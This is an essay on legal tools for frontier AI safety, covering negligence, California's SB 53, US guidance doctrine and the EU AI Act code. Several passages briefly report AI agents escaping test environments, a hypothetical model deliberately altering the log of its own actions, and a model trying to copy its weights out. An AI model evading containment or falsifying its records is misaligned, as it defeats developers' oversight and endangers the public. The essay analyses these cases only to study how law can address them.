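OpenAI's response to the California lawsuit shows how evidence of industry practice can help either side in a negligence case. According to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026), the company complained that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge" that every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI may have been no more careless than the other labs if they all struggle to contain their agents, but it could have foreseen the problem if every lab had identified it.

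Courts sometimes weigh a precaution with a formula that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. In a common version, a company is careless if it omits a precaution whose cost *B* is less than *P* × *L*, where *L* is the loss an accident would cause and *P* is how much the precaution would lower its probability. Suppose better isolation of test servers costs $5 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a damaging escape from 20% to 5%. If an escape would cost other people $50 million, the benefit is 15% of $50 million, or $7.5 million a year. This exceeds the $5 million cost, so the developer should pay for the isolation.

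Suppose a $5 million precaution guards against a catastrophe that would cost $100 billion. If it lowers the probability by one in a thousand, it is worth $100 million and leaving it out would be plainly careless, but if it lowers the probability by one in ten million, it is worth only $10,000 and leaving it out would be reasonable. Honest experts could disagree by that much about an event that has never happened, so a court applying the formula could reach almost any result. Ordinary containment failures are easier to judge because courts would have some past incidents from which to estimate *P*. OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

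Van der Merwe and his co-authors also think courts may adapt better than regulators because they can judge each precaution on its facts, and that companies may find it harder to lobby many courts than one agency. Yet they conclude that a country forced to choose between negligence law and regulation for frontier AI should probably choose regulation. If a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. The threat of damages also does little to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt the company anyway. Most cases settle, and those that don't can take years or decades. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, so a judgment about one of them may concern precautions that nobody uses any more.

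Plaintiffs are already suing AI developers. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the claims include two counts of negligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*. In November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same broad California statute as the attorney general's case. The groups want the court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). A House Democrat has also circulated a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

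*LabMD* doesn't bind California's courts, but they face the same practical difficulty. An order to stop developing new models would be clear but extremely broad. California's attorney general asks for an order against risky activities like those that led to the Hugging Face attack. A judge who agreed would have to do a regulator's job, specifying which tests were too risky and what isolation would make them acceptable.

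### Holding developers to their own words

SB 53 mostly spares judges that job by letting the state penalise a developer for not following its own framework. *Trust but Verify*, a study of SB 53 by Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this arrangement as a response to an "evidence dilemma". If lawmakers act too soon, they may entrench policies that don't work, but if they wait, serious harm may come first. SB 53 lets developers design their own precautions because they have much of the expertise, but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check and later lawmakers can use.

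If the Hugging Face attack, the best-known containment failure so far, did not trigger a mandatory report, California is missing some of the evidence that was supposed to justify waiting. Ziosi and colleagues accept that the state must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and say SB 53 should not be the last word. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California in August to strengthen it.

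Disputes can also arise when a developer's own words are unclear. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the safety report for the model, states that this was the first release the company treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives its developer or sabotages its work, and said OpenAI appeared not to have them.

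OpenAI answered that it needed those safeguards only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that this model lacked such autonomy. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, thought the original text wasn't ambiguous at all.

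OpenAI's reading may be right, but the timing is a problem. A promise constrains a developer very little if the developer can explain what it meant on the day the promise might have been broken. A court could read an unclear promise against the company that drafted it, as courts often do with contracts, but nothing in SB 53 requires that. Only the attorney general can enforce the act (McGuireWoods, 2025), so The Midas Project can't take the question to court under it. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

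A similar argument followed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had committed in its Preparedness Framework to "halt further development" of a model with "Critical" cyber abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the models had plainly reached that level. But he conceded that the threshold refers to finding unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and outsiders did not know whether the flaws in this attack were severe enough.

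By then it was also uncertain whether the law covered this document. In May OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy SB 53. In it, OpenAI committed to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offense, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the Midas Project complained in September that OpenAI had released three models since then without any tiers. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the newer models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, but the Midas Project replied that this framework has no assessment for loss of control.

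The September complaint is much stronger than the February one because anyone can check whether a report contains a tier. The possible penalty is small, though. At $1 million per violation, the maximum is $3 million if each release counts once, or $12 million if each missing tier counts. Unfortunately, the comparison also gives developers a reason to promise less, since OpenAI would have been safer had it promised only to "consider" loss of control. Officials could counter this by deciding how detailed a framework must be, a choice that Ziosi and colleagues leave to California, but they would then be writing part of the rule themselves.

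Published promises can also expose a company to legal action outside SB 53, so a company that promises little faces less of this risk. In September the state subpoenaed OpenAI and said it was monitoring the industry's compliance with California law more broadly, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state's November complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The FTC had earlier taken a similar approach against Wyndham, calling its privacy policy deceptive.

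### Why some want binding rules

Supporters of binding rules think both kinds of open standard are too weak for severe risks, because a lawsuit comes after the damage and a developer can write an undemanding framework. They want a public body to decide, before anyone builds the system, which precautions developers must take. They also care about how that body makes its decisions.

*Guidance Documents and Regulatory Beneficiaries*, by the administrative law professor Nina Mendelson (2006), counts more than 2,000 guidance documents that the US Environmental Protection Agency issued between 1996 and 1999, and more than 1,600 from the federal workplace safety agency. Agencies generally issue such documents without notice and comment and state that the documents are not binding. Mendelson explains that the procedure matters because companies often change their behaviour in response to guidance,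 and agencies increasingly say that they will usually follow what they have published.

This is hardest on the people the law is supposed to protect. A company that finds guidance too strict can ignore it and defend itself if the agency sues. People who find it too lenient have no similar way to contest it, because the agency won't sue a company that followed its guidance.

Suppose New York's AI office posted a note saying that a developer may give 200 business customers early access to a model and call it evaluation, without filing a report. Developers would probably rely on the note immediately. A hospital that depends on one of those customers would lose information about the model's risks, and it would have had no chance to comment on the policy or object to it in an enforcement case. If the office proposed the same policy as a legislative rule, the hospital could object, the office would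 have to respond, and a court could strike down the rule if the response was inadequate.

Industry critics have nearly the opposite complaint, that informal policy binds companies without making the agency accountable. In *Wyndham*, for instance, the court counted the FTC's earlier complaints and its business guide as part of the company's fair notice. But a complaint that ends in a settlement records only what the FTC alleged, and the agency never had to defend the guide against public comments. A company that disagrees can wait for the agency to sue and then fight, but most would rather comply than pay to litigate.

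Binding rules should also last longer. An agency can usually withdraw guidance as easily as it issued it, perhaps in the first week of a new government, while repealing a legislative rule normally takes another round of notice and comment and a reasoned explanation. But policies made without a legislative rule can also survive a change of government. Vester's *Turning Square Corners* describes how courts have examined policy reversals more closely since the Supreme Court's 2020 decision in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents*, and have struck down some that upset the expectations of people a policy protected. The department had used a memorandum to create the policy in *Regents*, which shielded many immigrants who had arrived as children from deportation. Enacted duties can also be repealed quickly. New York's legislature removed the duty to implement "appropriate safeguards" about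 three months after the governor first signed it.

Opponents of binding rules reply that the public procedure is slow and less public than it looks. Murphy (2012) describes major American rulemaking as complex, burdensome and opaque. Agencies make most of their decisions before they publish a proposal, and the comment period then serves almost entirely to build a record for the courts. Seifter (2016) adds that interest groups dominate participation. Companies with large staffs can also overwhelm an agency with data, letters and meetings, and few of the people at risk from frontier AI could match that. The hospital would therefore probably have less influence than a developer, but it would have none over a note issued without warning, so Mendelson's comparison still holds.

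The danger that detailed rules will lock in poor practice is more serious. Rules written in 2024 might well have focused on what chatbots tell their users, and a developer could have spent heavily on compliance while its test environment stayed insecure. But van der Merwe and his co-authors described an escape from a test environment that year, so the risk was foreseeable.

Some precautions also seem unlikely to go out of date soon. According to the attorney general's complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. A rule requiring developers to detect within hours that an agent has left its test environment would address that failure without prescribing how to train a model. A lasting rule on how capable a model may become before its developer must stop would be much harder to write.

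### Three points that divide the four views

Much of the disagreement about safe harbors, worked examples, open standards and binding rules comes from different assumptions about three things. The first is binding force, meaning whether a court will hold developers and regulators to what a document says, and whether companies will follow it even if a court won't. The second is gaming, which means meeting the wording of a requirement while defeating its purpose. The third is pace, or whether the people who write and apply the law can keep up with AI.

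| View | Binding force | Gaming | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbors | Courts will honour the protection | Developers who do only the minimum will still be careful enough | Regulators will revise the conditions before they go stale |
| Worked examples | Developers will follow examples even where courts need not | Developers will reason from the examples in good faith | Regulators will keep adding examples as new cases appear |
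| Open standards | Someone will enforce a vague duty, or a developer's own framework | Uncertainty will make developers careful, not evasive | Cases will settle important questions while the answers still matter |
| Binding rules | Informal documents give the public too little protection | Drafters can foresee most ways around a rule | A rule will still make sense when it takes effect |

A regulator has to make tradeoffs between the columns. Options with more legal force are usually slower. Precise wording makes a duty easier to enforce, as OpenAI's missing risk tiers show, but it also makes it easier for a developer to work out the minimum it must do to comply.

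## What legal force guidance has in the United States

Guidance can affect firms, the agency that published it and the courts, but it may bind one of them without binding the others. Suppose a state office publishes guidance saying that a developer's report of a safety incident is on time if it is made within five days of an engineer's first written warning. A developer that takes ten days has not necessarily broken the law, because only the statute can make it liable. The office would have trouble suing a developer that reported on day four, but a judge might still interpret the statute differently.

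Under federal law, a valid legislative rule binds firms and the agency, and courts enforce it. Guidance binds nobody, so the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs federal rulemaking, exempts it from notice and comment. The exemption covers "interpretative rules", in which an agency explains what existing law means, and "general statements of policy", in which it explains how it plans to use its discretion.

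The distinction between legislative rules and guidance becomes unclear when an agency publishes a document as guidance and then treats it as law. Someone sues, arguing that the document is a legislative rule that skipped the required procedure, and a court has to classify it. Franklin, in *Legislative Rules, Nonlegislative Rules, and the Perils of the Short Cut*, considers this classification perhaps the most vexing problem in administrative law. Judges have complained that "considerable smog" surrounds the distinction.

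### Eight feet of fence

Patrick Hoctor raised lions, tigers, cougars, snow leopards and ligers on a farm outside Terre Haute, Indiana. The Department of Agriculture had adopted a regulation, after notice and comment, requiring animal housing to be "structurally sound" and to contain the animals. Hoctor kept his cats in pens, put a fence around the pens, and built another fence around the whole 25-acre compound. A government veterinarian suggested making this outer fence six feet high, and Hoctor did. The next year the department told its inspectors in an internal memorandum that dangerous animals must be behind an outer fence at least eight feet high. From 1990 an inspector cited Hoctor several times because his fence was two feet too low, and the department eventually penalised him.

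The department argued that its memorandum merely interpreted the regulation. Its lawyer told the court that a six-foot fence has no structural strength between six feet and eight. Judge Richard Posner, writing for the Seventh Circuit in *Hoctor v. United States Department of Agriculture* (1996), admired the argument but rejected it. An interpretation has to follow from the text it interprets, and a duty to contain animals doesn't imply a fence of eight feet rather than seven and a half or ten, since several heights would work about equally well. Choosing among them is a legislator's task, so before choosing one the department had to hear from the dealers who might need to rebuild their fences. The court threw out the penalty.

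Some numerical thresholds count as interpretation. Raso (2010), in *Strategic or Sincere?*, describes a regulation that required mine owners to report every "diagnosed" case of lung disease. Owners disagreed about what a diagnosis was, so the mine safety agency announced that an X-ray showing disease above a particular level counted as one. A court allowed the agency to do this without notice and comment, and Posner distinguished it from the fence case because the agency could point to established medical criteria. Raso thinks the court could have written an equally convincing opinion against the agency.

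Posner also suggested how the department might have kept its eight-foot minimum. It could have said that it couldn't imagine a lower fence being secure, and so would presume that any lower fence was insecure unless the dealer showed otherwise. Hoctor could then have argued that his inner fence was enough, or offered to dig a moat. The presumption would have tied the number to the purpose of the regulation. The court left open whether the department could have proved that this particular fence was too low, given the animals, the terrain and the nearby roads.

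The 30-day data limit in the invented safe harbor for model weights has the same weakness as the fence. A federal agency could not make 30 days a requirement just by posting a memorandum, because nobody can derive 30 rather than 20 from "reasonable measures". A rebuttable presumption that anything faster is inadequate would be more likely to hold up. A worked example would probably be safer still, because the agency would judge one developer's arrangements without choosing a number for everyone.

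### An agency that bound itself

Hoctor challenged a requirement, whereas a safe harbor contains a promise, which mainly constrains the agency that makes it. But Colburn's *Agency Interpretations* quotes Kenneth Davis, a leading scholar of administrative law, who wrote in 1948 that if a prosecuting agency announces what it will not prosecute, "the result is closely akin to a rule".

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set an "action level" of 20 parts per billion for aflatoxins, poisons that mould produces in corn, and told producers that it might take them to court if their corn exceeded it. The FDA had not used notice and comment, and a coalition of groups and citizens sued. The FDA replied that action levels did not bind producers or the agency itself.

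In *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit largely accepted the point about producers. To stop a shipment of corn at 25 parts per billion, the FDA would still have had to prove that the corn was adulterated under the statute. But the court concluded that the FDA had bound itself. The agency's lawyer conceded that it would be "daunting" to persuade a court that the FDA could prosecute someone whose corn was below 20 parts per billion. FDA regulations also described an action level as "defin[ing]" when food was adulterated, and producers above the level needed an exemption. The court held that the action level was a legislative rule and therefore invalid.

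Judge Kenneth Starr dissented, arguing that the only question was whether a document has the force of law in a later case. This one did not, he reasoned, because the FDA would still have to prove adulteration in that case. Several scholars have since built a broader proposal on his dissent. Courts would stop classifying documents and ask only whether the agency used notice and comment. An agency that had not used it could still publish what it liked, but would have to justify its policy anew each time it enforced the law.

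Franklin objects, much as Mendelson does about guidance in general, that this leaves out the people whom a lenient agency fails to protect. The corn litigation supports this objection. The groups also complained that the FDA let producers blend contaminated corn with clean corn until the mixture fell below 20 parts per billion. The agency admitted that blended corn was adulterated, but the court held that it could not make the FDA prosecute anyone. The groups could therefore win only on their challenge to the missing procedure.

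Their victory was modest, because the court said that the FDA could still publish action levels as long as it did not treat them as binding. In 1990 the agency rewrote its regulations to call them guidelines for prosecutors, which removed some of the certainty they had offered. They remain influential, according to Open Casebook's *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young*.

### Why a reliable safe harbor needs more procedure

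The conflict between certainty and informality is clearest in a case about PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. A company that wanted to clean up PCB waste by its own method had to show the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the method posed no "unreasonable risk of injury to health or the environment". The regulations did not say how to assess that risk, so the agency published guidance with two ways to do it.

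An applicant could calculate cancer risk using a recognised potency factor, between 0.04 and 2.0 depending on the mixture and type of exposure, and then account separately for other dangers such as liver damage and harm to the immune system. Or it could use a single factor of 4.0 to cover all these risks. Risk in this method is roughly the dose multiplied by the factor, so using 4.0 made the same dose count as twice as risky as using the highest cancer factor, and a hundred times as risky as using the lowest. But it saved the applicant time and money, because the EPA would accept 4.0 "without requiring further justification".

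This was in effect a safe harbor, with a demanding condition and a valuable promise. General Electric challenged the document as a legislative rule. In its main brief, the EPA praised the convenience of the 4.0 factor, but in a later brief it denied that it was bound to approve an application that used the factor. The D.C. Circuit questioned that denial in *General Electric Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2002), because an applicant who read the document could reasonably rely on it. The court quoted the law professor Robert Anthony's remark that a document can be binding in practice if companies can treat it "as a norm or safe harbor by which to shape their actions". The document also stated that applicants who chose the longer method "must" cover certain dangers. The court concluded that the EPA should have used notice and comment.

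The more firmly a regulator commits itself to a safe harbor, the more likely a court is to require notice and comment. If the regulator skips that procedure, a court may strike the safe harbor down unless the regulator has promised little, in which case developers have less reason to pay for the precautions the safe harbor describes.

The earlier example of a developer for whom a favorable ruling is worth $100 million shows how quickly a safe harbor can lose its appeal. The developer expected to gain $60 million by spending $20 million on precautions under the open standard, or $65 million by spending $35 million to qualify for the safe harbor. Suppose the safe harbor is only guidance and may fail because the agency changes its mind or a court strikes it down. Suppose also that the $35 million of precautions would satisfy a court 85% of the time without any safe harbor.

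| Chance that the safe harbor fails | Overall chance of compliance | Expected gain after costs | Better than $60m under the open standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | $65m | Yes |
| 20% | 97% | $62m | Yes |
| 33% | 95% | $60m | No difference |
| 50% | 92.5% | $57.5m | No |

A developer would tolerate some doubt, but at even odds it would go back to spending $20 million, and the public would lose $15 million worth of precautions.

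A court can treat a program as a legislative rule even if the agency calls it voluntary. The federal workplace safety agency once promised fewer and lighter inspections to employers that met conditions it had no authority to impose directly. According to Raso, the D.C. Circuit held in 1999 that this program was a legislative rule because the reward was so large that employers had no real choice. Raso could easily imagine another court deciding the opposite. A federal AI regulator that offered lighter inspection to audited developers would face the same argument.

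Tax guidance can bind both taxpayers and the IRS. Hickman (2013), in *Unpacking the Force of Law*, notes that taxpayers may face penalties for disregarding revenue rulings and notices, even though the IRS maintains that these documents lack the force of its regulations. In a dispute over refunds of a telephone tax, an appeals court said that one notice "binds the IRS". A trial court concluded from this that the notice was a legislative rule, and invalidated it because the IRS had issued it without notice-and-comment rulemaking.

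This does not prove that agencies intend to evade the procedure. Raso analysed newly available federal data and found that agencies did not frequently use guidance in place of important legislative rules. An agency can run into the problem just by trying to give companies a clear answer.

### How far a court will follow the agency

A judge may accept a document as guidance and still not be persuaded by it. The main federal test for how much weight guidance deserves comes from *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), in which workers at a Texas packing plant wanted overtime for the nights they spent on the premises waiting for fire alarms. The official who administered the wage law had published a bulletin about waiting time. The Supreme Court said the official's views did not control the courts but deserved weight according to their thoroughness, reasoning and consistency. Under this test, a worked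 example that explains its conclusion should count for more than an unexplained answer in an FAQ.

For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine of 1984, courts often accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still consult the agency's view under *Skidmore*.

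Guidance lost less from *Loper Bright* than regulations did, because the Court had already presumptively excluded it from *Chevron* deference in 2001. How much weight courts now give guidance under *Skidmore* is less clear. Colburn cites a study of 104 appeals court decisions between 2001 and 2006, which found that *Skidmore* worked rather like *Chevron* in practice. But judges were used to deferring then, and they may be less inclined to do so after *Loper Bright*.

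Courts apply a separate doctrine when an agency interprets its own regulation. The department relied on a generous version of it against Hoctor, under which the agency's reading controlled unless it was "plainly erroneous". The department still lost, because it had skipped notice and comment. The Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019). A judge must now first try every ordinary method of interpretation. If the regulation is still ambiguous, the judge defers to the agency's reading only if it is reasonable, represents the agency's official position, draws on its expertise and reflects its considered judgment. A regulator therefore can't count on adopting a vague regulation and filling it in later with memoranda.

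Agencies can still have discretion over AI safety after *Loper Bright*. The Court acknowledged that Congress sometimes grants discretion on purpose, including by using words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A judge then decides how far the discretion extends and whether the agency reasoned properly within those limits, but does not choose the policy.

An agency's power to settle the meaning of a vague word like "reasonable" depends largely on whether the statute tells the agency to write rules or only imposes a duty on developers. Suppose Congress wrote, "The agency shall issue regulations requiring developers to take reasonable measures against theft." If the agency then adopted the 30-day limit after notice and comment, a judge who preferred 20 days would probably have to uphold it. If Congress instead wrote only, "Developers shall take reasonable measures against theft," a court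 would decide what the duty requires. The court would give a guidance document recommending 30 days as much weight as its reasoning deserved.

### Protection for those who relied on it

A company that follows an agency's guidance may have a defense against prosecution even if a court later finds that the agency misread the law. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), the government prosecuted the company under an 1899 statute for discharging waste into a river without a permit. The Army Corps of Engineers, which administered the statute, had long read it as covering only waste that obstructed ships. The Supreme Court decided that the statute covered other waste too, but held that the company should have had the chance to show that the Corps's regulations had misled it.

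That was a criminal case, and the Court's reasoning rested on fair warning. A company facing a civil penalty or a lawsuit by an injured person has much less reason to expect the same treatment. Congress has therefore written reliance defenses into some statutes. The Truth in Lending Act, for example, protects lenders that follow the official commentary in good faith, even if the agency later withdraws the passage they relied on or a court finds it invalid. This lets lenders use the commentary's examples without first asking whether a court would agree with them.

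The Portal-to-Portal Act of 1947 gives employers a similar defense against claims for unpaid minimum wages and overtime. The employer must prove that it relied in good faith on a written ruling, interpretation or enforcement policy from the head of the federal Wage and Hour Division. A lawyer's opinion or a conversation with a local inspector does not qualify. In a 2006 letter, for example, the Labor Department told lenders that mortgage loan officers with typical duties were not entitled to overtime, but it reversed that position in 2010. An employer that had relied on the letter could use the defense for overtime left unpaid between the letter and the reversal, but not afterwards.

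These defenses largely avoid the problem that made the PCB document fail. The legislature grants the protection, so the agency doesn't have to bind itself to give companies certainty. Past conduct stays protected even if a court later strikes the guidance down. But the defenses also take remedies away from the people the law was meant to protect. A worker whose employer followed a mistaken letter loses the back pay, much as the victim of an AI-assisted fraud would lose a claim under some of the proposed AI safe harbors.

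SB 53 contains only small protections of this kind. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A developer that described its risks in the way an official had recommended could probably use this exception. The exception would not help a developer that reported an incident late because it had relied on an official's reading of "discovering". The act also treats a developer as compliant if it puts the required information about a new model in a larger document, such as a system card. This safe harbor has the full force of a statute, but it only settles where to publish the information.

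### Why companies follow guidance anyway

Companies often obey guidance that no court would enforce. To find out why, Nicholas Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, interviewed 135 people in federal agencies, industry and advocacy groups, and published the results as *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019). He found that the pressure to comply is often real, and that it comes more from the laws agencies administer and how companies are organised than from agencies trying to coerce them.

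The pressure to follow guidance is strongest when a company needs a permit before it can sell a product, because even a successful lawsuit challenging the guidance would delay the sale. A company that deals with the same agency constantly also wants to keep the agency's goodwill. Compliance officers tend to favor following guidance, partly because their training and careers depend on taking it seriously. Few companies will risk an enforcement action to win a legal argument if the action would be ruinous even if they won.

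These pressures would be much stronger under some AI laws and proposals than others. If the regulator approving models under Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act published a note on which tests it expected to see, almost every applicant would run them. A developer that thought one of the tests was pointless could argue against it, but would risk months of delay while a competitor released its model. California requires no approval, and its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for a company with billions in revenue, so a developer there could more easily ignore a note it disliked. Its safety and legal staff might still want to follow the note, particularly because departing from official advice would look bad in a negligence case.

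Parrillo also asked why officials stick to guidance they are free to depart from. If an agency makes an exception for one company, that company's competitors complain of favoritism. To answer them, officials have to examine the request, write down their reasons and apply the same reasons to the next applicant, which takes staff they may not have. So guidance can become binding in practice without anyone intending it. The frontier AI industry has few companies, which should make individual exceptions more manageable, but these companies compete fiercely and would notice any exception made for a rival.

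Interviews are better evidence of how these pressures work than of how common they are. But they suggest that saying guidance isn't binding will change its legal status more than its practical effect. If so, a regulator should consult the people its guidance affects even where the law doesn't require it.

### California's bar on underground regulations

State agencies follow their own states' procedural law, and California's is stricter than the federal version. California law has no general exemption for interpretive rules. A California agency may not issue or enforce any "guideline, criterion, bulletin, manual, instruction" or similar document that amounts to a regulation unless the agency has adopted it through the formal procedure. A document that breaks this law is called an underground regulation.

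The leading case concerned boat crews who carried workers and supplies to oil platforms in the Santa Barbara Channel. They were on duty 12 hours a day at a flat daily rate without overtime. The state labor agency at first decided case by case whether California's wage orders covered sailors, based on factors such as how far a vessel travelled and where its crew lived. It later put a general policy in its manual that applied the orders to crews who lived in California and were hired there, if their vessels sailed only between California ports or returned to the same port. Two boat companies argued that the policy was void.

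In *Tidewater Marine Western, Inc. v. Bradshaw* (1996), the California Supreme Court unanimously held that they were right about the policy. A document is a regulation if the agency intends it to apply generally and if it implements, interprets or makes specific the law the agency enforces. To apply generally, it need not cover everyone, as long as it "declares how a certain class of cases will be decided". The manual met both conditions. The court recognised that this could discourage agencies from explaining the law at all, but said that only the legislature could create an exception.

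The companies lost the case anyway. The court gave the manual no weight, read the wage orders for itself, and concluded that they covered the crews. It pointed out that otherwise an agency could in effect repeal a law by restating it in an improper document. The court later adopted the same agency's method for calculating overtime on flat bonuses because it found the method persuasive, according to CalChamber's *High Court Decisions Leave Employers with Uncertainty*. A court can therefore adopt an agency's reasoning even if it gives the agency's document no deference.

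Now suppose the attorney general wants to explain when a developer "discovers" an incident under SB 53, and posts a version of the earlier altered-log case on the office's website:

> On day 1 an engineer notices that a model has altered the log of its own actions. On day 4 a colleague concludes that the alteration was deliberate and materially increased catastrophic risk. On day 18 a committee confirms this. The developer discovered the incident on day 4.

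The example meets the second half of the test because it interprets SB 53, which the attorney general enforces. The first half is more debatable. The attorney general could argue that the example decides only its own facts, not a class of cases. A developer would reply that there is no actual case, since the attorney general invented the facts to show all developers how the office will count the 15 days. The developer would probably win. The California Supreme Court described a written policy that is "unrelated to a specific case" and predicts future decisions as essentially legislative, and the example fits that description well.

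Softening the guidance to a rebuttable presumption might not help. Posner thought that such a presumption would have put the eight-foot fence rule on firmer ground, but California courts had already held that a bulletin creating one was a regulation. The attorney general also could not easily claim that day 4 is the only possible reading. When the labor agency made a similar argument, the court answered that the agency would not have needed to put its reading in a manual if no other reading were reasonable.

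Adopting the example formally would solve this problem only if the attorney general has the power to do so, and SB 53 gives the attorney general no general power to define its terms. Formal adoption would require the state's version of notice and comment, followed by review by the Office of Administrative Law, which checks regulations for clarity, necessity and consistency with the law. Following this procedure doesn't give an agency any power that the legislature has withheld. The attorney general may therefore be unable to publish the example either informally or formally.

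California agencies have a narrower option, which is to answer individual questions in advice letters without the formal procedure. They may also publish a summary of their past letters and decisions, provided they add no commentary. If a developer wrote in about what its engineer had found, and the attorney general replied that day 4 was the date of discovery, a summary of that letter with the names removed should be lawful. The summary might contain exactly the same words as the invented example, but California law treats it more favorably because it answers a question somebody really asked.

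This route has drawbacks. The attorney general might not want to advise companies that the office may later sue, and developers might not want to tell that office about a possible violation. The summary would also be no more binding than the letters. Because there are so few frontier developers, the collection might grow by only a few letters a year. Still, a handful of answers about "discovering" and "substantially modified" would cover much of what developers most need to know.

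California's emergency office, which receives incident reports, can issue a reporting form and instructions without going through the formal rulemaking procedure, but any regulation contained in them must still go through it. The form could include a box for the "date of discovery". However, an instruction telling every developer to enter the date of the first written warning could be void, because it would interpret the act for all of them.

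The simplest fix would be a short amendment to SB 53. The legislature could let a named official publish examples after a brief comment period and exempt those examples from the rest of the procedure. It could also protect developers that follow them in good faith, as Congress did for lenders.

### What New York can do instead

New York's AI office, DIGIT, has the rulemaking power that California's officials lack, so it could publish the same example, take comments and put it in a regulation, where developers, the state and the courts would have to respect it as long as it stayed within the act. (Whether the example would count as fully as the text around it is a separate dispute, which the office could settle by saying so.)

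The office could also act faster because New York's administrative procedure law, unlike California's, exempts interpretive and general policy statements from rulemaking procedures if they only explain and have no legal effect in themselves. New York courts treat a statement as a rule if it sets a fixed, general principle that the agency applies without regard to other facts. A statement that any modification using more than 1% of the original computing power is "substantial" would probably be a rule, but three examples that depend on how the model's capabilities changed probably would not.

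A developer that wants a firmer answer can ask a New York agency for a declaratory ruling, a formal statement of how the law applies to particular facts. The ruling binds the agency unless a court sets it aside, and the agency can change it only for the future. This gives a single developer something close to a safe harbor without a new regulation.

| Document | Does it bind developers? | Does it bind the office that issued it? | What would a court probably do with it? |
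|---|---|---|---|
| California attorney general's invented examples | No | No, because they are probably void | Give them no deference and read SB 53 itself |
| California summary of past advice letters | No | No more than the letters did | Follow the reasoning if it is persuasive |
| New York explanatory examples | No | Not legally, though the office may find them hard to abandon | Consider them |
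| New York declaratory ruling | Only the developer that asked, if anyone | Yes | Uphold it if it reads the act correctly |
| New York regulation containing examples | Yes | Yes | Apply it if it is within the act |

In New York, DIGIT would issue the ruling, but only the attorney general can sue for the largest penalties, and a ruling that binds DIGIT does not clearly bind the attorney general. If DIGIT told a developer that loosening a filter was not a substantial modification and the attorney general disagreed, the developer could show the judge the ruling as evidence that it had acted reasonably, but it might still lose. A regulation would bind both offices. Without one, DIGIT could ask the attorney general to sign its examples before publishing them.

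## What legal force codes and guidelines have in the EU and the UK

American courts often have to decide after the fact how much force an agency's document has. EU and UK legislatures have settled more of this in advance by stating in the statute what a company gains by following a particular code and what it risks by departing from it.

Suppose a developer sells a frontier model in the EU, a thief copies the model's weights, and the developer reports the theft four days after noticing it. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer to report serious incidents "without undue delay" and to give the model "adequate" cybersecurity protection. The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these duties, has to decide whether four days was too long and whether the security was good enough.

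### From the Act to a harmonised standard

Only the AI Act imposes the duty. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, access models to evaluate them, order providers to reduce risks, and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A provider can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

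The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds detail to the EU AI Act's requirements. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with the AI Office's help. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting, and participants could comment in four rounds, but the experts did not need anyone's agreement.

The Code replaces some of the Act's vague words with numbers. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists the Code's deadlines for reporting incidents: a provider has two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The Code also recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before its release. A provider must also set a security goal that covers at least the threats from criminals and other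 non-state outsiders, and from insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out. The provider must then take "appropriate" measures to meet that goal, a word nearly as open to dispute as the Act's "adequate".

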